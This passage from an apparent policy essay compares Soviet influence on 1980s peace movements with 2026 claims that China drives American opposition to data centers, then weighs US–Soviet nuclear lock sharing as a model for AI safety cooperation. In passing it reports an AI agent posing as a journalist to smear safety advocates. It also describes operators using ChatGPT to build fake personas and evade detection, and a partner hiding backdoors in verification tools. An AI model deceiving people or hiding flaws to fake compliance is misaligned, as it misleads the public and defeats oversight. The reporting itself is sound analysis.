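After the East German archives and some Soviet archives opened, historians could check the earlier suspicions. Wettig, in *Die letzte sowjetische Offensive im Kalten Krieg* ("The Last Soviet Offensive in the Cold War"), reviews a 2004 book by Michael Ploetz and Hans-Peter Müller that used these records. The book shows that the published Soviet guidelines for the "struggle for peace" were working instructions, though Western readers had often taken them for ideology. Party secretaries from the Soviet bloc met repeatedly between 1978 and 1983 to plan the campaign, and East Germany's official Peace Council helped carry it out in West Germany.

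Gerhard Wettig argues that Communists strongly influenced the movement's choices at decisive moments, though he does not claim they ran all of it. In his account, their influence came mainly from the rule that all participating groups had to agree on joint actions, which gave Communist groups a veto. They could block criticism of Soviet missiles and push aside activists who wanted to work with dissidents in the East, so the protest was aimed almost entirely at NATO.

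Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann accept the archival findings but reject what they see as Wettig's picture of a movement under remote control. They first argue that protests against nuclear power plants had already given the West German movement momentum by the mid-1970s. The Protestant group Living Without Armaments began in 1976 and published its pledge to live without military protection in 1978. By 1983 about 25,000 people had signed it.

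About 300,000 people rallied in Bonn on October 10, 1981. Almost 700 groups supported the rally, and only a minority of them had ties to the West German Communist Party. In October 1983, about a million people joined rallies in four cities. In surveys, 2.7 percent of West German adults considered themselves active in the peace movement, and another 45 percent thought they might join.

The Soviet bloc had tried to influence West German politics since 1949, but earlier peace campaigners had kept their distance from Communists. A roughly constant Soviet effort cannot by itself explain why protest grew so much around 1980. CIA analysts made the same point in 1982, noting that Communist groups had failed with similar tactics for about two decades. But a constant effort can have a larger effect when the public mood changes. The May 1982 estimate called the mood the most favourable to Soviet methods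 since the Second World War, which helps explain how Moscow could have sped up a movement it did not create.

Nehring and Ziemann think the more interesting question is why activists who disliked Soviet socialism chose to cooperate with people they knew to be Communists. They answer that cooperating across the ideological divide was itself a protest against the Cold War. They also object that theories of a Moscow-controlled campaign overstate Communist influence and tend to reproduce the Kremlin's view of itself. CIA analysts had noticed a similarly inflated view in the World Peace Council, whose leaders often congratulated themselves on their successes although they had usually contributed least to the biggest demonstrations.

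Wettig's comparison of countries is weak support for his case. He writes that France and Italy stayed quiet because their Communist parties had fallen out with Moscow and did not support the protests with organization or money. But France had its own nuclear weapons and was not going to host the missiles. CIA analysts found in November 1982 that the Italian Communist Party was the main force in Italy's peace movement, for domestic reasons, and they counted Italy among the countries with the largest demonstrations.

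Wettig's argument about the message is stronger. The Krefeld text left out the SS-20, and a consensus rule favours whoever is most willing to say no. However, almost 700 groups needed a rule like this to march together, and it did not stop the Greens from acting on their own. In May 1983 Kelly and other Green members of parliament unfurled banners in East Berlin calling for disarmament in East and West, and the police sent them back across the border.

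Nehring and Ziemann themselves give an example of Communist influence in Britain. They report that most of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament refused to seek contact with independent peace groups in Eastern Europe, and they attribute this to traditional Marxists and Communist Party members in its ranks. Those members were British and may have needed no instructions from Moscow, but the refusal still suited Soviet officials because those Eastern European groups would have criticized both sides.

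### The American freeze campaign

American activists proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, the campaign's supporters rallied in Central Park in New York in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That November, President Reagan said foreign agents had worked to help instigate the movement and keep it going.

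One source for such charges was *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, a Reader's Digest article by John Barron, who had written a well-known book on the KGB. Barron accused the Kremlin of exploiting humanity's longing for peace through secrecy, forgery, terrorism and fear. He drew on Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had fled from Japan in 1979 and knew firsthand how Moscow planned active measures. Such a defector can be a good witness to what the KGB intended, but he is less useful for explaining why Americans who had never met a Soviet agent joined a march.

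On September 29, 1982, Senator Jeremiah Denton put Barron's article into the Congressional Record while objecting to a resolution for a national Peace Day, which the Senate had just passed unanimously. The entry is now in a second Reagan Library folder, titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). The resolution's supporters included Peace Links, a women's group founded by Betty Bumpers, the wife of an Arkansas senator. Denton said that officials or published accounts had connected two of the organizations advising Peace Links to Soviet fronts. The group's leaflet lists fourteen advising organizations, including the American Association of University Women and the General Federation of Women's Clubs. Even if Denton was right about the two, he gave no evidence that they had shaped the group's views, and he conceded that the group might be helping Moscow "unwittingly".

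CIA director William Casey sent Reagan supporting material on November 16. He reported that in March 1982 the KGB had told its agents to collect information on the antiwar movement's leaders, slogans and plans. He also reported that KGB officers were to persuade participants in the New York demonstration to blame the arms race on the United States alone. Casey did not say in his memo that anyone at the rally followed these orders. The paper he attached on Western Europe concluded that the main impetus for protest outside Italy came from non-Communists.

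Edward O'Malley, the head of FBI counterintelligence, testified about the American peace movement to the House Intelligence Committee. The White House paper *Soviet Influence in the Peace Movement*, held by the Reagan Library, quotes him as saying that KGB officers had asked their contacts to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and distribute leaflets, and that some officers were directly involved. The paper presents this testimony as support for Reagan's statement.

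According to Time's *The KGB*, O'Malley also said that a Communist front, the U.S. Peace Council, was among the organizers of the New York protest and had reportedly tried to steer criticism away from the Soviet Union. But he said the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement. His testimony therefore supports the claims that Moscow tried to influence the movement and had contacts inside it, but contradicts the charge that Soviet agents created or controlled the freeze campaign.

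The freeze campaign's central demand was that both superpowers stop the arms race, while Soviet propagandists wanted Americans to hold Washington solely responsible for it.

### Grading the four claims

The table below grades how well the evidence supports each claim about the three campaigns.

| Claim | Neutron weapon | NATO's missiles | American freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moscow tried to influence the movement** | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
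| **It reached the movement** | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| **It changed the movement's size or message** | Moderate | Moderate for speed and message, weak for size | Weak |
| **It changed Western policy** | Weak to moderate | Weak | No good evidence |

The campaign against the neutron weapon is the best case for Soviet influence on Western policy. CIA analysts thought the peace organizations of 1977 and 1978 were Communist fronts or close to being fronts, and Carter put off production of the weapon. Wettig writes that the outcome served as proof that such a campaign could make the West give way.

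But Carter had other reasons to hesitate and might have made the same decision without Soviet influence. He wanted the allied governments to commit to taking the weapon, and they were reluctant to do so in public. Bahr's attack came within weeks of the first news reports, and some leading members of Schmidt's government shared the fear that the weapon would make a nuclear war confined to Europe more likely. The Soviet campaign probably made it harder for those governments to agree, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. In 1981 Reagan ordered production.

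The Soviet missile campaign failed in its main aim of preventing deployment. The historian Philipp Gassert records that the West German parliament debated the dual-track decision 37 times before it approved 108 Pershing II and 96 cruise missiles on November 22, 1983, a month after the largest protests. Voters had given the Christian Democrats, the firmest supporters of deployment, a clear victory that March. Soviet leaders' confidence in the peace movement may even have backfired. Wettig writes that they saw no reason to make concessions that might have kept Schmidt in office, because they expected "peace forces" to replace him. Helmut Kohl replaced him instead and stationed the missiles.

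The Netherlands is a partial exception. Public opposition there delayed deployment until later events made it unnecessary, so protest clearly affected policy. The German Historical Institute's *Nuclear Armament, Peace Movements, and the Second Cold War* (2009), a report on a historians' conference, notes that the Dutch nevertheless remained strongly attached to the Atlantic alliance. The Interchurch Peace Council was stronger than the Dutch Communists, and the estimate of May 1982 noted that the public was already receptive when the Soviet campaign began. The Soviet contribution to the delay is therefore hard to identify and probably small.

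In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, including the SS-20. Reagan had proposed a version of this "zero option" in 1981, when many peace activists dismissed it as public relations. Some activists thought their own pressure had pushed him to make the offer. If they were right, the movement did influence policy, but in favour of mutual restraint, whereas Soviet leaders had wanted to block NATO's missiles and keep their own.

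Realists can reasonably argue that the INF Treaty became possible because NATO had deployed missiles it could trade away. Wettig adds that the failure of the Soviet campaign against the missiles drove Soviet leaders into an arms build-up that exhausted the country and led Gorbachev to change course. Other historians give more weight to Gorbachev's own ideas or to Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. The treaty does not settle which explanation is right, but it is poor evidence that Soviet manipulation had disarmed the West.

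### What follows for appeals to a common danger

Foreign support for an appeal does not show that the danger it warns of is unreal. Suppose someone thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, then learns that Moscow supports protests against it. If Moscow would support them with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, because they weaken NATO in either case, the odds should stay even. Soviet support would count against the danger only if Moscow were more likely to support the protests when the danger was unreal. Helge Heidemeyer told the 2009 conference nearly the opposite, concluding that East German propaganda succeeded only where Western societies already had worries of their own.

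Foreign support for a petition is a reason to check whose weapons its proposed remedy would limit, since officials who pay for a petition presumably expect their state to gain from it. The Krefeld Appeal asked for restraint from the West alone. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, its success would have moved West Germany and its allies toward the payoff of 0 and the Soviet Union toward 5. The freeze asked both superpowers to stop, the outcome worth 3 to each. Both campaigns appealed to the same fear of nuclear war, but the realist objection applies much better to the Krefeld Appeal.

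A rival's influence on a campaign is easiest to see in what the campaign leaves out. Soviet officials worked hardest to keep their own SS-20 missiles out of the slogans, and they became uneasy when Western activists began to mention them. Checking for omissions is also useful with appeals about AI, including any caught up in [charges that China is stirring up opposition to American data centers](#the-2026-claims-that-china-drives-opposition-to-american-data-centers). If a foreign sponsor supports limits on American developers but resists the same limits at home, there is reason to distrust its intentions and insist on terms that bind both countries. The sponsor's conduct is not evidence about whether advanced AI can escape its makers' control.

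A stronger realist argument than Soviet manipulation is that even a true and sincere appeal can put more pressure on a democracy than on its rival. This would hold even if the KGB had never contacted an activist. At the same conference, Jeffrey Herf stressed that the Soviet Union could exploit the openness of Western societies without having to worry about its own public. Many Western protesters directed their demands at NATO because they thought they could not influence Moscow.

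This asymmetry is real, but in the early 1980s it did not force most Western governments into unilateral restraint. In Britain and West Germany, people who would accept the missiles if governments tried arms talks slightly outnumbered those who opposed them on any terms. The dual-track decision gave the first group what they asked for, an offer to limit both sides' missiles and a promise to deploy if the talks failed. Eastern governments also faced some pressure. East German officials had praised the Western protests for their own purposes, and within months they were threatening to expel teenagers from school for wearing a peace badge.

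## The 2026 claims that China drives opposition to American data centers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, a large majority of Americans came to oppose data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Some investors and officials blamed China. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". President Trump said that "a big part of it is China".

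If the 2026 claims are right, China is exploiting American opinion today as Moscow tried to exploit the Western peace movements. The same four questions need checking: whether China tried to influence the opposition to data centers, whether it reached that opposition, whether it changed it, and whether it changed policy as a result.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's charge

The fullest version of the claim comes from Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on May 18, 2026, describes three channels of influence: state media, a network of American nonprofits, and European billionaires.

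The state media campaign is public. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed AI data centers for higher energy prices in several American regions, and in March 2026 the newspaper China Daily ran a similar story about electricity bills. Lyman points out that the Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers.

Neville Roy Singham, an American who made a fortune in software and lives in Shanghai, finances the nonprofits. Entities he controls sent about $278 million to six of them between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that the network's output closely follows Chinese government positions. One member, the antiwar group CodePink, which Singham's wife co-founded, criticized two of Meta's data center projects in January 2026 and linked them to a "new Cold War on China".

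The European money has little to do with China. Lyman cites more than $2 billion in grants to American advocacy groups from donors such as the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation in Geneva. The blogger Andy Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, replies that most of these grants were spread over ten years or more and went to hundreds of groups working on climate, health and other causes. Some of those groups later opposed data centers. Lyman links Oak to Beijing through its grants to reduce pollution from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction program. Masley could establish the size of only one of those grants, which was $1 million in 2018.

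### How the second report counts a party's role

Lyman's second report, published on June 29, is about the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party many of whose leaders are also executives of Singham's nonprofits. It covers 21 local campaigns in 14 states. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, a companion website, the party was a "critical mobilizer" in campaigns that delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of projects.

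The website also describes what the party did in each place, and its role varies a great deal. In Monterey Park, California, the party was one of six partners in a coalition. In Prichard, Alabama, it helped two other groups that led the campaign. The $23.6 billion is the sum of just five projects:

| Project | Value | The party's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | Supported a residents' group | The developer withdrew |
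| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | Led the campaign | The county paused permits, then adopted a two-year moratorium |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | Worked with a local coalition and another socialist group | The city refused to annex the site, and the project moved to county land |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | Two chapters brought residents to city hall | The council refused to rezone the site |
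| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Publicized a campaign that a residents' group led | Google withdrew |

Residents' groups led the campaigns in DeForest and Franklin Township, which make up 55 percent of the total. The Tucson project is going ahead outside the city limits. The website describes the party as leading the campaign only in Prince George's County, where $5 billion is at stake. Lyman calls the total a conservative estimate because at least five other stalled projects had no published value, but adding projects would not show what the party contributed to any of them.

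To measure the party's effect, Lyman would have to compare these campaigns with similar ones that the party did not join. His list contains none, though there were many to choose from. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Lyman's list has ten local moratoria and one permanent ban, about 2 percent of that number.

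Masley accepts that the party mattered in Prince George's County, where it trained residents to canvass and collected 20,000 signatures. He also notes that it did substantial organizing in Charlotte, North Carolina. But these would be cases of Chinese influence only if Singham directed or funded the party and Beijing directed or funded Singham.

Neither link is established. Masley finds no proof in the second report that Singham funds the party. The party dates from 2004, long before he began financing his network, and a former associate of his says that it controls two of the nonprofits, so the party may influence his network rather than the other way around. For the link to Beijing, Lyman cites Indian police, who alleged in a 2024 case about a news outlet that the Chinese government was the network's "ultimate paymaster". Singham and groups he has supported deny acting at China's direction,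 and according to The Daily Wire they have faced no charges of wrongdoing. Lyman grants in the second report that American opposition to data centers is "real and mostly homegrown".

### Covert accounts and their audience

The best evidence of a covert Chinese attempt is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on June 10. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for English comments and comic strips about data centers raising household electricity bills. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish a work report on building believable Facebook personas and avoiding detection.

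The data center campaign drew little genuine engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. A second banned group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put this operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an influence campaign spreads, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

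OpenAI needs data centers and was a target, so it had a motive to exaggerate the threat. This makes it more believable when it concludes that the campaign failed. But it could see only operators who used its models and the accounts connected to them, and a more careful operation would probably have avoided an American company's product.

Researchers who track foreign influence have found little else. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a research group at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much," and said Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers but thought China had no need to make them.

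In July the New York Times reported on an analysis by Alethea, a company that sells threat intelligence. Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, a small share of their coverage of AI. Russian operators were more aggressive, and some invented stories about data centers in Armenia. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) objects that nearly every example translates or reposts work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

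Some foreign pages have an audience. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account run from Bangladesh that has 44,000 followers and repeatedly warns of harm from data centers. Alethea thought such pages looked like engagement farming, or posting whatever attracts attention to earn money. Such a page shows that the subject is popular, but not that China is behind it.

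### An accusation withdrawn

Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, made the most specific accusation. In May 2026 his plan for a giant data center in Box Elder County, Utah, met strong local opposition. O'Leary said on Fox News that his team had traced the opposition to the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies, which he called "cells" working for the Chinese government. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

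On June 25 O'Leary announced that he had "no evidence" that China funded either organization or the people he had named. Fox News broadcast a correction, and most of those people sued him for defamation.

Congress had already taken up the broader accusation. On June 4, relying largely on Lyman's first report, the leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and two presidential advisers for a briefing. Six days later, Senator Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". His letter linked the $2 billion from European donors to the same campaign, so a reader could easily mistake it for Chinese money.

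### How fast opinion moved

Heatmap, a news outlet that covers climate and energy, has polled Americans repeatedly on data centers. In August 2025, according to Pluribus News, 43 percent would have supported one near their home and 42 percent were opposed. Futurism reports that 51 percent were opposed in February 2026. By May, opposition had reached 71 percent. Thubron, in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, adds that 55 percent were strongly opposed and names rising electricity costs as one of the main reasons. In August 2026, Heatmap polled 2,045 registered voters, and about three-quarters were opposed.

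This rapid change does not match known Chinese activity, though its speed can look suspicious. OpenAI's banned operators were active during the winter, and their posts attracted little attention. Masley dates the Singham network's coverage of data centers to mid-2025 or later, by which time local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. He traces the worry about water, which he calls people's biggest stated concern, to articles that Bloomberg and the New York Times published in May 2025.

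Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Fortune (2026) that anyone who doubts the opposition is genuine should go to a town hall meeting. Attendance at these meetings shows that the opponents are real residents rather than fake accounts, but not where they got their information.

There is strong evidence that China tried to influence this debate through open propaganda, and good evidence that it tried through one small covert operation, although OpenAI did not trace that operation to the central government. The evidence of contact with local campaigns is much weaker, because nobody has documented a Chinese official paying or advising one. The Party for Socialism and Liberation strengthened the movement in at least one county, but nobody has shown that it was acting for China. Nobody has traced a decision by an American council or legislature to Chinese influence either.

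A realist can fairly answer that secret influence is meant to leave no trace, and the Soviet germ weapons programme did stay hidden for years. That is a good reason to investigate Singham's finances, but it doesn't justify assuming that an investigation would explain why three-quarters of voters object to a data center, since power bills and land use already explain much of that opposition.

### Senator Sanders's panel on existential risk

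Even proof that China influenced these local campaigns would be little evidence about appeals to a common danger, because a person can object to higher bills, heavy water use or a huge building near home without believing that advanced AI threatens humanity. The two causes do share a remedy, since blocking enough data centers would slow AI development whatever the opponents' reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders supports both. In March 2026 he introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, and on April 29 he held a panel at the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI.

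The panel had four guests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). They were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese specialists who joined online, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Krueger compared building superintelligence to "summoning an alien species", Responsible Statecraft reported. Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together on AI as they did to prevent nuclear war, and Xue said the international response had been "not very effective", according to the transcript from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

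Critics attacked the guest list before the event began. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen among them. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll accused the senator of working with people closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Lyman called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign".

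The critics are right about the official ties. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fox News reported that he also chairs an AI governance committee backed by the science ministry and that Zeng is tied to the committee. An audience should know this and not treat either man as a detached observer. But the ties were public, and Lyman offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing arranged the invitations. Masley's simpler explanation is that the two are among the best-known Chinese specialists in the field. Zeng served on a UN advisory body on AI, and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with leading Western researchers.

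Lyman also makes the timing look closer than it was. He says Xue criticized American chip controls in a CGTN interview "less than three months" before the panel, but he dates the interview to February 2025, fourteen months before the panel. Sanders's bill came 107 days after a letter from more than 230 organizations demanding a moratorium, and Lyman treats that interval as a sign of coordination. Masley went through the letter's 231 signatories and found two with loose ties to Singham's circle.

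The bill fits poorly with Lyman's theory. Beijing wants an end to American chip controls, but Masley points out that the bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to any country without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China. A better realist objection is that the moratorium would stop construction only in the United States, which is unilateral restraint no matter who supports the bill. This objection applies less well to the panel, where Sanders promoted an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements.

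Lyman accepts that Washington and Beijing may one day have to negotiate on AI safety, but wants to keep foreign influence out of the American discussion until then. But Americans can hardly judge whether joint limits are possible without hearing from Chinese specialists, including some who hold official posts. Lyman also describes the choice as "not between AI or no AI but between American AI or Chinese AI". That assumes each country will control what it builds, which Krueger disputed.

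### Accusations against AI safety campaigns

No one appears to have publicly accused China of funding or directing a particular AI safety group. The attacks on Sanders's panel come closest. In a July letter to the Justice Department, Representative Gooden (2026) raised Singham's influence on "American AI discourse", a phrase broad enough to cover debate about AI risk, but his examples concerned infrastructure, the supply chain and technology development. Concern about AI risk also extends well beyond the left-wing groups in Singham's network. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), Tegmark jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

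Safety campaigners have faced a different accusation, of extremism rather than foreign funding. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* recounts an email to PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, from a journalist writing about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". The publication Model Republic found that the journalist was an AI agent working for a news site whose ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI, an American company.

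This evidence does not rule out Chinese interference in AI safety campaigns. The operators OpenAI banned focused on electricity bills, a grievance that millions of Americans already had. If fear of losing control of AI becomes as widespread, foreign operators will have the same reason to exploit it.

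## Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

The United States helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer, which is the best historical counterexample to the claim that rivals cannot cooperate against a common danger. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviets basic designs for the permissive action link, a device that blocks the use of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. This cooperation came after the Soviet Union had rejected international inspectors in 1946 and before it secretly broke the biological weapons ban in the 1970s.

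### Why Washington wanted Soviet weapons locked

American officials first wanted the device for their own weapons, many of which were kept on allied bases in Europe with very little protection. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, from 1961, describes a site where a single American serviceman had custody of two nuclear weapons already loaded on aircraft. A force whose name is still classified could have flown away with them. One participant said that worries about command and control had already led to work on a "permissive link".

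President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans were under way to fit them with permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use, according to the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one. In June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying the devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

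The same reasoning applied to Soviet weapons, because a missile launched by accident or by a rogue officer could destroy an American city or start a war. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the sharing as an attempt by the United States to make itself safer by making its rival safer.

The help went in one direction, from the Americans to their rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that early links were simple enough for Americans to describe without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. RAND considers earlier contact between the two sides' specialists an important reason for the success.

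The exchange avoided the commitment problem that had helped defeat the 1946 plan, because Moscow made no promise it could later benefit from breaking. Moscow had its own reasons to prevent an unauthorized launch, so Washington did not need inspectors to check that Soviet engineers used the idea.

### The refusals to China and Pakistan

China asked for the same help in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

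The legal argument was weak in China's case. The treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested one in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Clinton administration withheld the technology in the early 1990s because it worried that sharing it might teach China too much about American weapons.

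RAND attributes the failure with China partly to a lack of earlier engagement. But Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes many contacts. Chinese scientists toured the laboratory in 1978, and Los Alamos weapons specialists visited Lop Nur in 1990. In 1994 Hecker led a delegation to the Chinese weapons laboratory at Mianyang.

According to Hecker (2026), the Americans learned from these visits that Chinese weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive around the core accidentally goes off at a single point. The weapons also seemed not to use explosives that resist accidental detonation, so safety depended on strict handling.

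Hecker proposed that the laboratories work together on science, nonproliferation and eventually warhead safety. The State Department limited the first stage to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised the work. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to Pakistani and North Korean missile and nuclear programmes. Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists under these restrictions.

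In June 1998 the two sides still managed to show Chinese officials in Beijing a complete system for protecting nuclear material. The programme collapsed the next year, after a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads.

Even with contact between scientists, the American government had to believe that the contact would gain more for the United States than it revealed to China. In the 1990s it did not believe this. Its refusal to help with permissive action links may have kept little from China, since Hecker and his colleagues suggested in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with them.

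Official cooperation between the United States and China later revived, and the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but the cooperation has since lapsed again. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, helped run a dialogue there in July 2026 to keep experts talking while the governments do not (NTI, 2026).

The legal obstacle was more serious with Pakistan, because it first tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and the treaty does not recognize it as a nuclear power. The US government debated sharing security techniques after those tests and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Government atomic scientists favoured sharing them, while State Department officials ruled that it would break the treaty and American law. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch" for turning off their weapons.

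The Bush administration helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons in other ways. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) puts the cost at almost $100 million over six years and mentions a debate over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details of its arsenal had weakened the effort.

RAND gives another reason for the refusal to Pakistan. American policymakers feared that a government more confident in its control over launches would keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger. Kerr and Nikitin (2007), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads unassembled, with the nuclear cores kept separately. That arrangement was itself a safeguard, and Pakistan might have abandoned it if it had good locks. The fear was reasonable, since Kennedy had dropped his objection to sending more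 weapons to Europe because of the plan to install links.

### What a relative-gains theorist would predict

Three conditions favoured sharing the lock with Moscow: an accident would have endangered both countries, the lock added little offensive power, and specialists from the two countries already knew each other.

A theorist of relative gains would expect a lock's lack of offensive power to matter most. Suppose sharing a lock is worth *a* to the state that gives it and *b* to the rival that receives it. The giver's net gain is *a* − *wb*, where *w* measures how much it minds the rival gaining. It should share if *a* is greater than *wb*.

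If the lock only prevents accidents, both states might gain 4, and the giver should share at any *w* below 1. If the lock also lets the rival keep more weapons ready to fire, the rival's gain might rise to 6 and the giver's fall to 2, so the giver should share only if *w* is below one-third. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how two governments equally worried about relative gains could reach opposite decisions about the same device.

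The shared danger is less helpful for telling the theories apart. Scholars such as Keohane, who emphasize what each state gains regardless of what others gain, would also expect it to encourage cooperation. A relative-gains theorist would add that the danger must fall heavily on the state sharing the technology. Soviet missiles were aimed at the United States, so Washington gained a great deal from locks on them.

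Grieco's argument gives no particular reason to expect earlier contacts to matter. A realist could say these contacts helped Washington estimate *a* and *b*, but in China's case better information did not produce agreement. Contacts probably make it easier to carry out cooperation that governments already want.

### Which AI safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine cooperation on technical AI safety by asking whether it could:

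- advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, including harmful abilities;
- improve a rival's strategic AI capabilities relative to one's own;
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks;
- give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The test about a rival's capabilities is close to Grieco's concern. The test about secrets corresponds to the American fear of revealing warhead designs, and the test about harm to the Pakistani fear of a kill switch.

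*Protocols* are written procedures and standards, such as company safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what all parties already know, so writing them jointly should reveal little and should not make any system more capable. The main risk is political, because states and companies often use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

*Verification* research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. Checking such a claim does not improve the model. The parties can also restrict what inspectors see, as the Open Skies Treaty did when it limited observation flights to certified sensors with an agreed resolution. But inspectors inside a data centre might learn about its chips and security systems, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall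 and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

*Evaluations*, or tests of what a model can do, are more sensitive. Testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own systems. For example, telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. Tests of cyberattack or weapons skills can also require secret knowledge, while tests for false or biased answers usually do not. Writing test questions together is less risky than giving a rival privileged access to an unreleased model.

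*Infrastructure* includes software tools and shared computing clusters for safety research. A partner could use a cluster to build something harmful or tamper with the shared system, though other users might notice. A simple software framework for running tests is much less risky than a cluster.

The table gives the ratings from Bucknall and colleagues, from least to most risky.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up or lead | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
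|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the areas best suited to cooperation, but they do not rule out the other two areas. Their ratings are expert judgements and cover only the risks, so an area can rank as safe because cooperation there would accomplish little. This may be true of some protocols.

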